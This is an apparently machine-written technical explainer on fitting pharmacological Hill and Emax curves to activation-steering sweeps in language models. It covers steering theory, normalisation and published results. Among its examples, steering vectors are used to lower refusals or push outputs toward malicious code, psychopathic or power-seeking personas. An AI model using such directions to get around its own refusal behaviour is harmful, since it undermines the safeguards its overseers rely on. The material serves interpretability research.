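# Fitting Hill and Emax dose-response curves to activation steering in language models

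## What is fitted to what, and what do the parameters mean?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording its prompt. While the model processes a text, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, which shifts the output toward some behaviour, such as more flattery or fewer refusals. A weak addition may have no visible effect, while a very strong one ruins the text.

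Pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its dose and fit a curve, usually the Hill equation or a simple case of it, the Emax model. The fit summarizes the plot in four numbers: the response without the drug, the most the drug can add to it, the dose that produces half of that added effect, and how steeply the effect rises with dose. The same equation can be fitted to a plot of behaviour against steering strength. The four numbers are easy to get, but what they mean for a steering direction, or for the model, depends on how well a drug curve describes steering and on how much of the curve anyone has measured.

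### Adding a direction to a model

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The running sum across layers is called the residual stream, a term that *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner's group steered, each vector has 1,600 entries.

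Since the layers add to the stream, an experimenter can add to it too. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the vectors at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" vectors from the "Love" vectors. The subtraction cancels what the two prompts share and, ideally, leaves what distinguishes love from hate. They multiplied this difference by a number, the injection coefficient, and added the result at the same layer while the model read a new prompt. When the new prompt was "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

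A single pair of prompts is a thin basis for a direction, so later work averages over many. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate this with code safety. They feed the model a set of safe requests and a set of malicious ones, average the activations at some layer within each set, and take the difference of the two means:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

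This v is the steering vector. To steer, they replace each activation h at that layer with

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where α is the strength. A positive α pushes toward the safe set, a negative one toward the malicious set.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a recent steering procedure in detail. It averages the activations of one group of items, subtracts the average of the rest, and rescales the difference to length 1. It then adds α times this vector at layer 40, at every token position, which leaves half of the network to process the change. It uses half of its 100 items to make the vector and the other half to test it. The model always picks the most likely next token, so only α can make two outputs differ. A run at α = 0 serves as the control.

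### Dose, readout and the steering curve

A steering curve plots the measured behaviour against the steering strength α, using runs repeated at several values of α. The strength α corresponds to the dose and, like a dose, needs a unit. Published sweeps stop at 1.5 in some studies and run past 4,000 in others, partly because only some experimenters rescale the steering vector v.

The choice of readout, the quantity on the vertical axis, matters more than it seems to. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list what earlier studies plotted against α, including the probability of a single next token, the probability of a target behaviour, the presence of a concept in the text, and the difference between two tokens' logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. When only two answers compete, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds of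 the first answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

Log-odds can rise without limit, but percentages stop at 100. Moving from 2% to 14% raises the log-odds from −3.9 to −1.8. Moving from 86% to 98% raises them by the same amount, but leaves only two percentage points for any further increase. A rising curve of percentages therefore has to flatten even if the log-odds keep climbing in a straight line, so a plateau at 100% may reflect only the scale.

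*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user), plots both readouts, a rate and a mean logit, over the same sweep of coefficients. On Gemma, the curves for critical-role vectors separate from the band of random-vector curves by the time the coefficient reaches 1,000, and the gap is widest at 2,000. On Qwen, the curves are steeper, and some conditions degrade at coefficients of ±500, so the study excludes those points. Most steering axes have a coherence limit like this, a dose beyond which the outputs are too incoherent to count as evidence about any behavior.

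### The Hill curve and its relatives

In 1910 the physiologist Archibald Hill wrote down an equation for how haemoglobin takes up oxygen as the oxygen around it increases. Pharmacologists later adopted it for the response of tissues, cells and patients to drugs. With a baseline included, it reads

$$E(D) = E_0 + \frac{E_{max}\, D^n}{EC_{50}^n + D^n}$$

Here D is the dose and E(D) is the response. At dose zero the fraction is zero, so the response is E0, the baseline. At very large doses the fraction approaches Emax, so the curve levels off at E0 + Emax. Some authors use Emax for this ceiling instead, which causes confusion when the baseline is above zero. When D equals EC50, the fraction is exactly half of Emax, which is why EC50 is called the half-maximal dose.

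The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness of the curve. The dose that gives 90% of Emax is 81^(1/n) times the dose that gives 10%. This ratio is 81 when n = 1, 9 when n = 2, and 3 when n = 4. For haemoglobin, n exceeds 1 because bound oxygen helps more oxygen to bind, and many readers of Hill curves have since looked for similar cooperation behind any large n.

The Emax model is the Hill model with n = 1. On a linear dose axis, its curve has no S-shape and is steepest at dose zero, then gradually flattens. With a larger exponent, the curve starts flat and then rises. In steering, the Emax model therefore predicts that the first small increase in steering strength changes the response more than any later increase of the same size, while a model with n = 2 predicts that it changes the response very little.

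The four-parameter logistic, common in laboratory software, is the Hill equation in other notation. It has a bottom (E0), a top (E0 + Emax), a midpoint and a slope:

$$E = \text{bottom} + \frac{\text{top} - \text{bottom}}{1 + e^{-n(\ln D - \ln EC_{50})}}$$

Multiplying out the exponential gives the Hill equation only if the logistic function uses the logarithm of the dose. Using the dose D itself gives a logistic-in-dose curve, which looks similar but has different parameters.

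To fit any of these, an analyst uses a computer to search for the values of all four parameters that bring the curve closest to the measured points, by least squares. *An unbiased metric of antiproliferative drug effect in vitro* (2016), a paper on cancer drugs, describes this practice. Steering doses, unlike drug doses, are often negative, and the Hill equation is undefined for negative D unless n is a whole number. A sweep through zero needs a separate curve on each side.

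### Two directions that change places

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team tests two steering vectors, A and B, for the same behaviour. It measures doses in the same unit and records the share of answers that show the behaviour. Without steering, the share is 2% for both. A has an Emax of 60 percentage points, an EC50 of 4 and an n of 2. B has the same n, an Emax of 93 percentage points and an EC50 of 9.

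| Dose | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 6% |
| 4 | 32% | 17% |
| 8 | 50% | 43% |
| 16 | 58.5% | 73% |
| Ceiling | 62% | 95% |

A works almost twice as well as B at dose 4, but B is clearly better at dose 16. The curves cross near dose 10, at about 54%. A team that tests only one dose can measure both effects correctly but can't tell that the curves cross.

In pharmacology, potency is how small a dose a drug needs, and efficacy is how large its effect can become. Direction A is more potent, while direction B has greater efficacy. Real drugs are often high in one and low in the other. For instance, a partial agonist may act at tiny doses but never produce the tissue's full response.

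EC50 is the half-maximal dose relative to each direction's own ceiling, so a direction with a low EC50 may still have very little effect. In this example, A's EC50 of 4 is the dose for 32% of answers, while B's EC50 of 9 is the dose for 48.5%. The doses needed to reach 50% of answers are much closer, at 8 for A and about 9.3 for B. Reaching 60% takes a dose of 21.5 for A but only 11.6 for B. Reaching 70% takes a dose of about 15 for B, and A cannot reach it at any dose.

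If the model's output becomes incoherent just above dose 10, B's advantage disappears in practice, because it occurs only at doses that produce no usable text. The last good measurement of B would be near 53%, and its ceiling of 95% would be an extrapolation from the equation.

### Who has fitted what

Researchers might use these fits for two purposes. The first is fair comparison. If a single strength cannot rank A and B, perhaps a table of half-maximal doses and ceilings can, and perhaps it can also rank layers and whole models. This requires the parameters to be stable. The second, more ambitious purpose is to infer mechanism. Pharmacologists have used the shape of a curve to argue about what happens at the receptor, and a researcher might likewise read a steep rise or a low ceiling as a sign of how the model's internal circuits produce the behaviour. This requires the parameters to correspond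 to something inside the model, which a good fit alone cannot establish.

Few papers fit Hill-type curves directly to steering data. They usually summarize it with a straight line, following Tan and colleagues' *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which measured a logit difference at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a least-squares line to the averages, and called its slope "steerability". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same multipliers and slope. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one slope for each combination of model and moral theme across 14 models. Its support for using a line comes from a detailed look at one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a line explained at least 90% of the variation for every theme.

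A slope is a sensible summary when the response is straight, which is more likely for a logit difference than for a percentage. Even then, the slope depends on the range of doses fitted. Through doses 0, 2 and 4, the best line for direction A climbs 7.5 points per unit of dose and the best line for B climbs 3.8. Through doses 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, the slopes are 3.4 for A and 4.6 for B, so the ranking reverses. A good linear fit also doesn't rule out a curve. Over the wider range, a straight line explains 98% of the variation in B's points, although they come from a Hill equation with a ceiling. Conversely, data that cover only the early, straight part of an Emax curve determine the ratio of Emax to EC50 but not the two values separately.

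Two other papers have fitted curves to steering data, but not Hill curves. *Why Steering Works* (2026) derives a formula from its own theory and fits it to sweeps of steering strength on a Gemma model, with separate pieces for positive and negative strengths that must meet at zero. The formula explains more than 95% of the variation for most methods. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a Bayesian model of how the response depends on steering magnitude, and its predictions for held-out data correlate at 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities. Several different formulas can fit smooth curves like these well, so a good Hill fit would be weak evidence that the Hill form is right.

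The most direct test so far is Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which fitted four-parameter logistics to eight combinations of model and behaviour across six models. The behaviour was refusal, which some vectors raised and others lowered. Pinto swept the dose of each vector twice, once in plain chat and once with the model working as an agent that calls tools over several turns. Earlier work had summarised the change between settings as a gain, which is the steering effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at one dose. In all five combinations that Pinto could score, the gain was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. Over the sweep, it rose from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 10 to 0.84 for one Qwen vector. This is the crossing of A and B in real data, except that the two curves come from the same direction in different settings.

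Pinto uses the pharmacological term "potency shift" for a change in the fitted midpoint. When Pinto compared five candidate curve shapes by the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for choosing among models, the four-parameter logistic ranked first in only one of the five combinations. Pinto therefore defends the direction of the shifts but makes no claim about the exact form of the curve.

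Refitting older sweeps will not add much. Pinto's rule for fitting a midpoint requires at least five doses, spanning at least a factor of four, with the midpoint inside that range. Of the 25 earlier sweeps that covered both chat and agent settings, only one met the rule in both. The seven-multiplier grid used for the steerability slope has three positive doses. With the baseline, that gives four points for four unknowns, so even the wrong curve can often pass through every point, and no data remain to test the fit.

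## What shape does theory predict for a steering curve?

A good fit is only weak evidence for the Hill equation. Pharmacologists have a better justification, because in the simplest cases the equation follows from how drug molecules bind to their targets. Transformers have no such binding step, and two theoretical accounts of steering instead predict a curve that is logistic in dose, or close to it. A Hill equation can still fit such a curve fairly well, but the half-maximal dose and the Hill coefficient then depend on how common the behaviour was before steering.

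### Why drug effects level off

A tissue has a limited number of receptors, the molecules that a drug attaches to. Suppose each receptor is either free or holds one drug molecule. Molecules attach at a rate proportional to the drug's concentration D and to the number of free receptors. They leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied ones. When the two rates balance, the occupied fraction is

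$$f = \frac{D}{K + D}$$

where K is larger the more readily the molecules leave. If the drug's effect is proportional to f, this is the Emax model, and K is the half-maximal dose. The curve flattens because free receptors run out. Half are occupied at D = K, 90% at 9K and 99% at 99K.

If n molecules had to attach to each receptor at once, Dⁿ and Kⁿ would replace D and K, giving the Hill equation. Belgacem (2025), in *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions*, traces the Hill functions of gene regulation to the same kind of equilibrium, but adds that real fits usually give fractional exponents, which don't correspond to a whole number of binding sites.

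Steering adds αv to an activation, so doubling α doubles the displacement at any α. The addition itself cannot saturate the way drug binding does when all the receptors are occupied. If a steering curve flattens, the cause must be in the computation after the addition or in the scale of the readout.

### A straight line in log-odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, attributes the flattening entirely to the readout. It assumes that a model represents a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, as a direction d in its activation space, and that an activation is a weighted sum of many such directions, nearly at right angles to one another. The log-odds of the concept equal the dot product of the activation with d (the sum of the products of matching entries) plus a constant.

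Steering at dose m adds m times d to the activation. This raises the dot product by m times the squared length of d, whatever the prompt. Every unit of dose therefore adds the same amount, a, to the log-odds. If the unsteered log-odds are b, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + a m)}}$$

The second equation is the logistic-in-dose curve. It flattens near 100% only because a percentage can't exceed 100, and each added unit of dose still raises the log-odds by the same amount.

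The paper interprets this in terms of Bayes' rule, by which the log-odds of a hypothesis equal its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Steering changes the prior. The evidence comes from examples in the prompt, which here are N earlier questions already answered in the persona's voice. Each further example counts for less than the one before, so the full formula for the odds o is

$$\ln o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

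where γ and α are constants for each dataset (this α has nothing to do with steering strength). According to the formula, adding examples slides the steering curve toward lower doses and leaves its slope in log-odds alone.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one set per persona, with personas including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the persona's answer. For each combination of dose and number of examples (from 0 to 128), they averaged this probability over 100 random sequences of examples, and they fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages. They then repeatedly left out about three neighbouring doses, refitted the constants, and predicted the missing values. The correlation of 0.98 on held-out data is the average over the five sets. The correlations for Qwen-2.5-7B,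 Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98.

That is impressive for four constants, but it is a weaker test of the steering curve's shape than it appears. Much of the variation in the 725 values comes from the examples rather than the dose. Of the 29 doses, 21 lie between −1 and 1, where the response is nearly linear anyway. A held-out dose usually has other doses close by on both sides, and for positive doses a Hill curve might predict the missing values equally well.

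The formula also holds only for doses between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilism sets. Bigelow and colleagues focused on doses over which the response changes in only one direction. They had tested doses as far as ±10, and at large doses the probability drifted back to 50%, with yes and no equally likely, even after many examples. *Why Steering Works* likewise describes log-odds that rise linearly only at small doses, then bend and level off.

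The theory describes each prompt separately, but the formula fits averages over prompts better than it fits the raw data. When prompts have different baselines, the average of their logistic curves is not logistic. For example, if two prompts have unsteered log-odds of −6 and −2, and each unit of dose adds 1 to both, their probabilities at dose 4 are 12% and 88%, which average to 50%. At that dose, the log-odds of the average rise by only 0.42 per unit of dose, compared with 1 for each prompt. A slope fitted to averages therefore partly measures how much the prompts differ.

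### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues arrive at a similar curve without assuming that concepts are directions. They calculate the effect of steering on a model far simpler than a transformer.

In their model, each concept is a group of tokens, and no token belongs to two groups. Every context consists of tokens from a single group, such as lowercase letters. A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same group as the context. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation. After training, its probabilities exactly match those in the data.

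The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that don't. Since the logits are linear in the context's vector, steering at dose m has a simple effect. It multiplies the probability of each token z by

$$e^{m M(z)}$$

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The number M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. It is above zero for every token of the target concept, and zero or below for all others.

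Let P be the total probability of the target concept's tokens. The paper's Theorem 3.6 comes down to

$$\ln\frac{P(m)}{1-P(m)} = r + \nu(m)$$

Here r is the unsteered log-odds, and ν(m) is a transformed dose. ν(m) grows at a rate equal to the average M among the target's tokens minus the average M among the rest, with each token weighted by its current probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the result with tanh, which is the logistic function rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

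If the gap stays constant, ν is proportional to the dose, and the curve is exactly the logistic of the belief model. Usually the gap changes, because steering favours the tokens with the highest M inside each group. Suppose the target concept has two tokens that are equally likely without steering, with M values of 1 and 3, and that M is 0 for every other token. The gap is 2 at dose zero and 2.76 at dose 1, where the second token is more likely than the first, and it approaches 3 as the dose increases. The log-odds therefore bend slightly upward. They would bend downward if M varied more among the other tokens than among the target's.

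The gap never closes in this model, so the log-odds climb without limit and P approaches a ceiling of 100% for every target concept. A lower ceiling in a real model must come from something these assumptions leave out or from how the experimenter measures the behaviour. The theorem applies to one context at a time, and both r and ν depend on the context, so the curve can shift along the dose axis from one prompt to another. Pinto used this dependence to motivate comparing midpoints between chat and agent settings.

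Other readouts have different shapes in the same model. The probability of a single token usually rises, peaks and then falls, as tokens with larger M overtake it. Among the target's tokens, only those with the largest M keep rising. A Hill curve can't rise and then fall, so a fit to the probability of one word could fail even if the concept as a whole follows the predicted curve. Near zero, the model's prediction error on its training text grows with the square of the dose, whether the dose is positive or negative. A Hill curve with n = 2 also starts out quadratic, so an exponent near 2 for a damage curve would need no special explanation.

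Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 real language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil and lying. For 12 prompts, they sampled 32 completions at each strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether each completion expressed the concept.

They describe the resulting curves as "mostly sigmoidal", and say the prediction was "more often true than false" across a wider set of concepts and layers. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and steering at early layers gave the worst ones. For the concept of evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of that early rise.

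This supports an S-shaped curve as a common pattern but can't show which S-shaped curve is right, because a Hill curve with n above 1 is also S-shaped on a linear dose axis.

### What normalisation does to very large doses

Both theories leave out normalisation, a step in real transformers. Before each block reads the residual stream, and again before computing the final logits, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. This preserves the vector's direction but discards most of the information in its length.

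Proposition 4.1 in the paper by Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows that, as the dose grows, the logits approach the ones the model would produce from the steering vector alone, which are the same for every prompt. At the last layer, the stream is the sum of the original activation, the steering vector times the dose, and the later layers' additions. Those additions stay below a fixed size however large the dose becomes, because the layers receive only rescaled vectors. The steering term therefore eventually dominates the sum, and only its direction is left after the last rescaling.

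The log-odds of any behaviour must therefore level off in a real transformer, at a value that depends on the direction of the vector. This value may be low, so normalisation is one possible cause of a low ceiling. In the experiments, the prediction error levelled off at large doses, as the proposition implies.

The standard length is the closest thing in a transformer to a limited supply of receptors. The more of it the steering vector takes up, the less remains for the prompt. That is only an analogy, but a rough calculation shows what it would do to the curve. Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, the later layers add nothing, and the log-odds are a linear function of the rescaled vector. Let s be the dose as a multiple of the activation's length. Then

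$$\ell(s) = \frac{\ell_0 + \ell_\infty\, s}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}$$

where ℓ₀ is the unsteered log-odds and ℓ∞ is the log-odds for the steering vector alone. With a baseline of 1% and a limit of 95%, the probability is 24% at s = 1, 64% at s = 2, 85% at s = 4 and 91% at s = 8. The remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly as 1/s, which is how the Emax model behaves at high doses. A logistic curve closes the same distance exponentially.

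How much normalisation matters depends on the dose at which the outputs become incoherent. At s = 0.3 the square root is only 1.04, so if that happens around this dose, the curve would be almost purely logistic over the usable range. Normalisation would bend the curve noticeably only at higher doses, where the outputs are unusable.

### What a Hill fit makes of a logistic curve

A Hill curve depends on the logarithm of the dose, so it responds to ratios, as Belgacem points out. Going from dose 1 to dose 2 is therefore as large a step as going from 4 to 8. A logistic curve responds to differences, so going from 1 to 2 is only as large a step as going from 4 to 5.

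Suppose a steering curve really is logistic in dose, with an upper limit of 1, a slope of a in log-odds per unit of dose, and an unsteered probability p₀. An analyst fits a Hill curve to it. The half-maximal response lies halfway between p₀ and 1, at (1 + p₀)/2. Its log-odds are ln((1 + p₀)/(1 − p₀)), and the unsteered log-odds are ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)). Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by a gives the half-maximal dose:

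$$EC_{50} = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\frac{1+p_0}{p_0}$$

A local Hill coefficient is the natural measure of steepness. It is the exponent of the Hill curve that matches the logistic curve's baseline, ceiling, midpoint and slope at the midpoint. Biophysicists use similar measures for curves that are not exactly Hill curves. For example, *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) defines an effective Hill coefficient at the level halfway between a sensor's resting and saturated outputs.

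A Hill curve has a slope of n·Emax/(4·EC50) at its midpoint. The logistic curve has a slope of a·p(1 − p), which at the same point equals a(1 + p₀)(1 − p₀)/4. Since Emax is 1 − p₀, setting the two slopes equal gives

$$n = a\,(1+p_0)\,EC_{50} = (1+p_0)\,\ln\frac{1+p_0}{p_0}$$

If the true curve is logistic, the slope a cancels out and the local Hill coefficient depends only on the baseline, so it contains no information about the steering vector. The table gives both numbers for four baselines. Its last column instead estimates n from the doses that produce 10% and 90% of the rise.

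| Unsteered probability p₀ | Half-maximal dose | Local Hill coefficient | n from the 10% and 90% doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9/a | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 4.6/a | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 2.4/a | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.1/a | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A behaviour with a 10% baseline gets a Hill coefficient of 2.6, close to the 2.8 that Belgacem quotes for haemoglobin, although the calculation includes no cooperativity. His rule for matching the two curves sets n equal to a times the dose at which the logistic reaches 50%. This gives nearly the same answer for rare behaviours, but it assumes a Hill curve that starts from zero and would give n = 0 at a baseline of 50%.

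The fitted half-maximal dose and Hill coefficient change with the baseline even when the vector's action doesn't. Suppose a few examples in the prompt raise the unsteered probability from 0.1% to 10%. In the belief model, the vector still adds *a* to the log-odds for each unit of dose, but the fitted half-maximal dose falls by almost two thirds and the coefficient drops from 6.9 to 2.6. These changes occur because the model starts closer to the behaviour, though a pharmacologist would conclude from them that the drug had become more potent.

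The local coefficient stays above 1, approaching 2·ln 2, or about 1.39, as the baseline approaches 100%. The Emax model is therefore wrong for every curve of this kind, including those with baselines of 50% or more, which have no S-shape at positive doses and look like Emax curves. With a 50% baseline, going from 10% to 90% of the rise takes about a 15-fold increase in dose, compared with 81-fold under the Emax model.

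*The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2025) shows that in gene regulation, even an activator with two binding sites can have an effective coefficient below 1. For a steering curve, a well-measured coefficient of 1 or less would be modest evidence against a plain logistic with a ceiling of 100%. It would not rule out a logistic response for each prompt, because averaging over unlike prompts flattens the curve. Normalisation also lowers the coefficient. In the example with a 1% baseline and a 95% limit, it is 2.7, compared with 4.7 for the plain logistic.

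A Hill exponent fitted over a whole grid of doses may differ from the local value, because the exponent that best matches a logistic curve changes along the curve. It is 1 at the smallest doses, where the response changes linearly with dose, and grows without limit at the largest. The least-squares estimate is a compromise between these values that depends on where the doses lie. The last two columns of the table differ by at most 0.3, but both calculations assume that the analyst knows the true ceiling. The error can be much larger if the grid stops partway up the curve.

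A Hill curve with n between 1 and 2 also has infinite curvature at dose zero, and Belgacem warns that measurements close to zero make the fitted parameters unreliable. Steering sweeps often include many doses near zero.

A single logistic curve covers both positive and negative doses, but a Hill fit needs a separate curve for negative doses, and the two Hill curves give different parameters for the same vector. With a baseline of 1% again, the half-maximal dose on the positive side is 4.6/a and the local coefficient is 4.7. On the negative side, the probability falls from 1% toward zero and is halfway there at a dose of 0.7/a, with a local coefficient of 1.4. Judged by half-maximal dose, the vector is more than six times as potent at suppressing the behaviour as at producing it, even though each unit of dose shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both directions.

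## Do measured steering curves level off?

Some measured steering curves level off, but the best-documented plateau occurs at doses that have already damaged the model's output. Most published sweeps end while the response is still rising, and in others the response collapses, jumps or barely moves. This limits the use of Hill and Emax curves, because a sweep without a plateau can't determine Emax or EC50, the dose that produces half of Emax.

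### A plateau in log-odds

The strongest evidence for levelling off comes from *Why Steering Works*. It measures effects in log-odds, which have no upper limit, so a flat stretch can't be caused by percentages reaching 100. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14, using questions about psychopathy, prompts about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

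Every prompt came with two ready-made answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. For a restaurant review, these could be praise and a complaint. The researchers computed the probabilities P₊ and P₋ that the model would give exactly these answers, and combined them into two readouts:

$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P_+}{P_-} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

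Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility is a proxy for competence, and falls when the model becomes more likely to write something else, such as gibberish. The split assumes that a loss of competence lowers both answers' probabilities by the same factor. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the positive answer from 6% to 0.6% and that of the negative answer from 2% to 0.02%. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4, while utility falls from −2.4 to −5.1. The model now favours the positive answer more strongly but is only a tenth as likely to give it. Utility is a rough measure of competence because it also falls if the model switches to a third answer that is good.

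Preference follows a nearly straight line at small doses, then bends and flattens at the largest doses in either direction. Utility peaks near dose zero, declines on both sides and eventually levels off. The curves were similar when the dose scaled a change to the model's weights instead of an added vector.

Preference therefore levels off, but only after utility has passed its peak. At the plateau, preference measures how the model ranks two answers that it has become less likely to write.

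### The validity-decay formula

To explain both curves, the paper assumes that ordinary activations lie near a thin region of activation space, called a manifold. The farther steering pushes an activation from this region, the less reliably the later layers process it. A validity factor D, between 0 and 1, stands for this reliability:

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-k}$$

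Here m is the dose, and α is the slope that preference would have if validity never declined. The constant m₀ is the dose at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold. L sets how far the dose can go before validity drops noticeably, and k sets how fast it drops after that. Utility follows the same formula without the αm term, because the paper assumes that a steering vector for a concept doesn't directly affect competence.

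The curve's behavior at large doses depends on k. The table shows how far preference rises above b, in multiples of α, when L = 100 and β and m₀ are zero.

| Dose | k = 1/4 | k = 1/2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 2.4 |

With k = 1/4 the curve keeps climbing, with k = 1/2 it approaches a ceiling of 10, and with k = 1 it peaks at dose 10 and then falls. The formula therefore allows a plateau but doesn't predict one. A drug's effect levels off because the receptors are full, whereas the steering curve levels off because the growing push along the concept's direction happens to balance the declining validity.

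### What a high R² leaves open

The formula fits very well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of at least 0.93 for every steering vector in the study. The table lists R² for preference, first on the data used in the fit and then on new test questions predicted with the same constants. The researchers computed one kind of vector from a difference of means and trained the other two, one on example answers (SFT) and one on preferences between answers (RePS).

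| Model and vector | Psychopathy | Power-seeking | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, difference of means | 0.97, then −0.14 | 0.99, then 0.99 | 0.99, then 0.75 |
| Gemma, SFT | 0.93, then 0.90 | 0.97, then 0.91 | 0.98, then 0.74 |
| Gemma, RePS | 0.99, then 0.98 | 0.98, then 0.89 | 0.95, then 0.65 |
| Qwen, difference of means | 0.98, then 0.86 | 0.95, then 0.94 | 0.98, then 0.80 |
| Qwen, SFT | 0.93, then 0.67 | 0.97, then 0.92 | 0.98, then 0.71 |
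| Qwen, RePS | 0.97, then 0.97 | 0.98, then 0.93 | 0.93, then 0.74 |

A negative R² means the curve predicts worse than a flat line at the average of the new data. Weight changes gave the worst results, with R² as low as −12 on AxBench after fits of 0.97 or better. AxBench had only eight test questions per concept, so chance may account for some of this. The psychopathy set had 100, yet the Gemma curve still failed there. Refitting the constants to those 100 questions raised R² to 0.89, so the form of the curve carried over to new questions but its constants did not. A different baseline could be enough to cause that, and it would cause the same problem for a Hill fit.

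The formula's flexibility is also a reason to doubt that the good fits support the manifold explanation. Each curve has nine constants, because m₀, L and k take separate values for positive and negative doses. Requiring the two halves to meet at zero removes only one degree of freedom.

More importantly, a different mechanism leads to the same curve. Set k to 1/2 and m₀ to zero, and let s be the dose divided by √L. Apart from the constant b, the formula becomes

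$$\frac{\beta + \alpha\sqrt{L}\,s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

This is the same curve that normalisation produced in the rough calculation above, with √L as the length of the activation. That calculation assumed only that the model rescales every vector to a standard length, with no manifold or loss of reliability, so even a perfect fit to the curve can't distinguish the two explanations. The fitted constants might, because simple normalisation requires k to be 1/2 and √L to be close to the activation's length for every vector at right angles to the activation. The manifold account doesn't fix either value.

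R² also doesn't measure the size of an effect. On the psychopathy questions, the Gemma curve for the difference-of-means vector has an R² of 0.97, but the vector raised the share of answers matching the trait only from 50% to 53%.

### Nearly straight curves

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports nearly straight response curves for 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral theme, which appears to contradict the idea of a plateau. The researchers steered 14 models toward five themes, such as care and authority, and had them rate statements from a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. They measured the response as the average rating implied by the probabilities of the five options. They used seven doses from −0.20 to 0.20, expressed as a share of the activation's typical length.

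That count depends on how the researchers chose the layers. For each combination, they tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those where a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. So almost every combination has at least one layer with a nearly straight curve, but the curves at other layers may well bend.

Curves that level off can also pass the 90% filter. A logistic curve that climbs from 2% at dose −0.20 to 98% at dose 0.20 is almost flat at both ends, but a straight line fitted to its values at the study's seven doses explains 95% of the variation, so the curve would count as linear.

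Most of the measured curves, though, were probably close to straight, because the sweep covered so little of the rating scale, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. The steepest slope the paper singles out is 2.62 rating points per unit of dose, for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. At a dose of 0.20, that amounts to about half a point on a scale that spans four.

The researchers had good reason to stop at a dose of 0.20. Up to that dose, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most about two percentage points in the 11 models they checked. At 0.40, several models lost more than four points. However, capping the dose to protect a model's abilities can end the sweep before the curve starts to level off.

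### Steerability, and when a slope is enough

Steerability, the slope of a line fitted to a steering curve, has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues based it on logit differences because these are calculated before the conversion to probabilities and should therefore change more linearly with the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses steerability to rank 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

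Another advantage of logit differences is that if the response to every prompt is a straight line, the average response is also a straight line, and its slope is the average of the individual slopes. Probabilities lack this property, as the averaging example in the previous section showed.

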